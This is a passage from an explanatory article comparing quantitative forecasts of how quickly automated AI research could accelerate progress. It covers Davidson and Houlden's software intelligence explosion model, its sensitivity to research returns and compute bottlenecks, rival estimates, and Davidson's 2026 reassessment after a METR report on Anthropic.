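They trust these numbers to one significant figure at most, so they give their main results as about a 60% chance of three years of progress within one year and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in that time.

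The years in the table are years of *total* AI progress, from hardware and software together, at the pace of roughly 2020 to 2024. Software accounts for half of that progress in the model, so a laboratory has to make six years of software progress in one year to count as making three years of total progress. Three years of total progress is a gain of about 3 orders of magnitude, and ten years is about 10. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took three years, as did the step from GPT-3.5 to o3.

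The result for three years mostly reflects the assumed initial speed-up. At r = 1, the laboratory needs a speed-up of more than 6× to fit six years of software progress into one, and 60% of the assumed distribution lies above that. The ceiling hardly matters, because it is always at least six years away.

Ten years of progress is harder to reach. It requires a ceiling more than ten years away, which has a probability of 60%, and in most cases an r above 1, which has a probability of 58%. Those two conditions alone would give a chance of about 35%. The actual estimate is 18%, largely because r keeps falling as a laboratory approaches the ceiling, so progress slows well before the headroom runs out.

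Nobody has evidence for this steady decline in r, and the results are very sensitive to it. The table gives the first-year gain for various paths of r, with the other inputs at their medians and the ceiling 11 OOMs away.

| Path of r | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|
| Starts at 0.6, falls steadily to zero | 1.5 OOMs |
| Starts at 1.2, falls steadily to zero | 4.4 OOMs |
| Starts at 2.4, falls steadily to zero | About 10 OOMs |
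| Stays at 1.2 until the last OOM | 10 OOMs in just over ten months |

The second and last rows have the same starting r and the same ceiling. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of its limits, or they might collapse much earlier, perhaps because further improvements need experiments too large for the laboratory's chips.

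The range for the ceiling is also too narrow. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors accepted that the real uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allows, which would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. But a wider range should also extend downwards, and a ceiling only 2 or 3 orders of magnitude away would make ten years' worth of progress impossible.

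Other modelling choices matter less or are easier to judge. Allowing time to retrain models changes the results by a percentage point or two. In another version, AI systems speed up research gradually before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years of progress within one year to 32%, because it begins earlier, when the median r is 1.7 and the ceiling is 14 years away. All versions assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check whether they are safe.

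### Where the disagreement lies

Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less, doubting that such an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If they are right, a laboratory starting at the median initial pace would make that tenfold gain in about three months and then stall with most of its headroom unused.

At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion might take years or seconds, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could plausibly take days or weeks. The median forecast in AI 2027 is less extreme. Davidson and Houlden convert it to roughly six years of progress in eight months, and their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

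Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also consider a large acceleration possible. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They use Ho and Whitfill's values of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, to calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. They hold r constant and assume that no other bottleneck appears, and a sceptic would dispute both assumptions.

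Much of the gap between these forecasts could come from their assumptions about how well research labour can replace experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r is proportional to α, the percentage by which the pace rises when labour rises by 1%. They hold α at 0.5 regardless of the amount of labour, which is correct only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1. If σ is below 1, α shrinks as labour outgrows the supply of experiments.

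A σ slightly below 1 is enough to stop the acceleration. In their calculation, full automation multiplies effective labour by about 231. Suppose labour and compute had equal weight before automation, and r would otherwise be 1.2. At σ = 0.9, research still speeds up about tenfold at first, but r drops to 0.85. At σ = 0.8, r drops to about 0.5, and at σ = 0.5, to almost zero.

With σ = 0.5, the initial speed-up is at most 2×. If later improvements get harder to find at the median rate, the first order of magnitude takes about two years and the second about eight. This would be close to the stall that Erdil and Barnett expect, but slower.

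Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each time software improves, and the shortage need not get worse. This holds if researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a fixed level of capability, but not if useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can never run more of those. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity close to zero in the second case. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say that more data are needed to settle the question.

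### Feedback through the wider economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2026) gives a more favourable result, but for a different situation, in which research happens in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector helps research in the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

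In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that remain hard to automate do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can use very little of that feedback, because it cannot install better-designed chips or spend extra revenue on more computing. It could still spend money on human experts or better data. The result therefore applies more to what happens after full automation if chip deliveries continue than to how far software could go alone. It also weakens the inference that the industry would stall if the software loop did, since growth in hardware could restart the loop.

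### Davidson's reassessment in November 2026

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which gave the first chance to compare these models with a laboratory where AI does much of the research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines each step of the feedback loop in turn.

Useful research labour at Anthropic grew a lot while its models' capability scores rose by about as much as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. Davidson had expected a rise of that size to add much less labour, and now considers the link between capability and labour much stronger.

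Progress sped up even though training compute was not growing faster. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without extra compute, but it changed Davidson's view only slightly. The finding does not test the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and it provides little information about algorithms that appear only at larger scales.

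Some of the acceleration seems to have happened because a given amount of research effort brought more progress. Davidson considers the link from research effort to capability a bit stronger than before.

The evidence for the first and last links overlaps, because the same doubling of progress cannot count in full for both. If AI labour caused most of the speed-up, little of it is left as evidence that research itself became more productive, and if it did not, the case for a large increase in labour is weaker.

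The middle link matters most when the chips are fixed, and it is the one Davidson learned least about. Anthropic's total compute was growing throughout, and if its experiment compute grew faster than before, even the minor update may be too large. Overall, Davidson thinks that the loop is now more likely to accelerate but "could still go either way", and that automation would make progress much faster even if the loop did not accelerate.

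Better estimates of r will require figures that laboratories do not publish. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With several years of such figures, economists could separate the effect of extra labour from that of extra chips.
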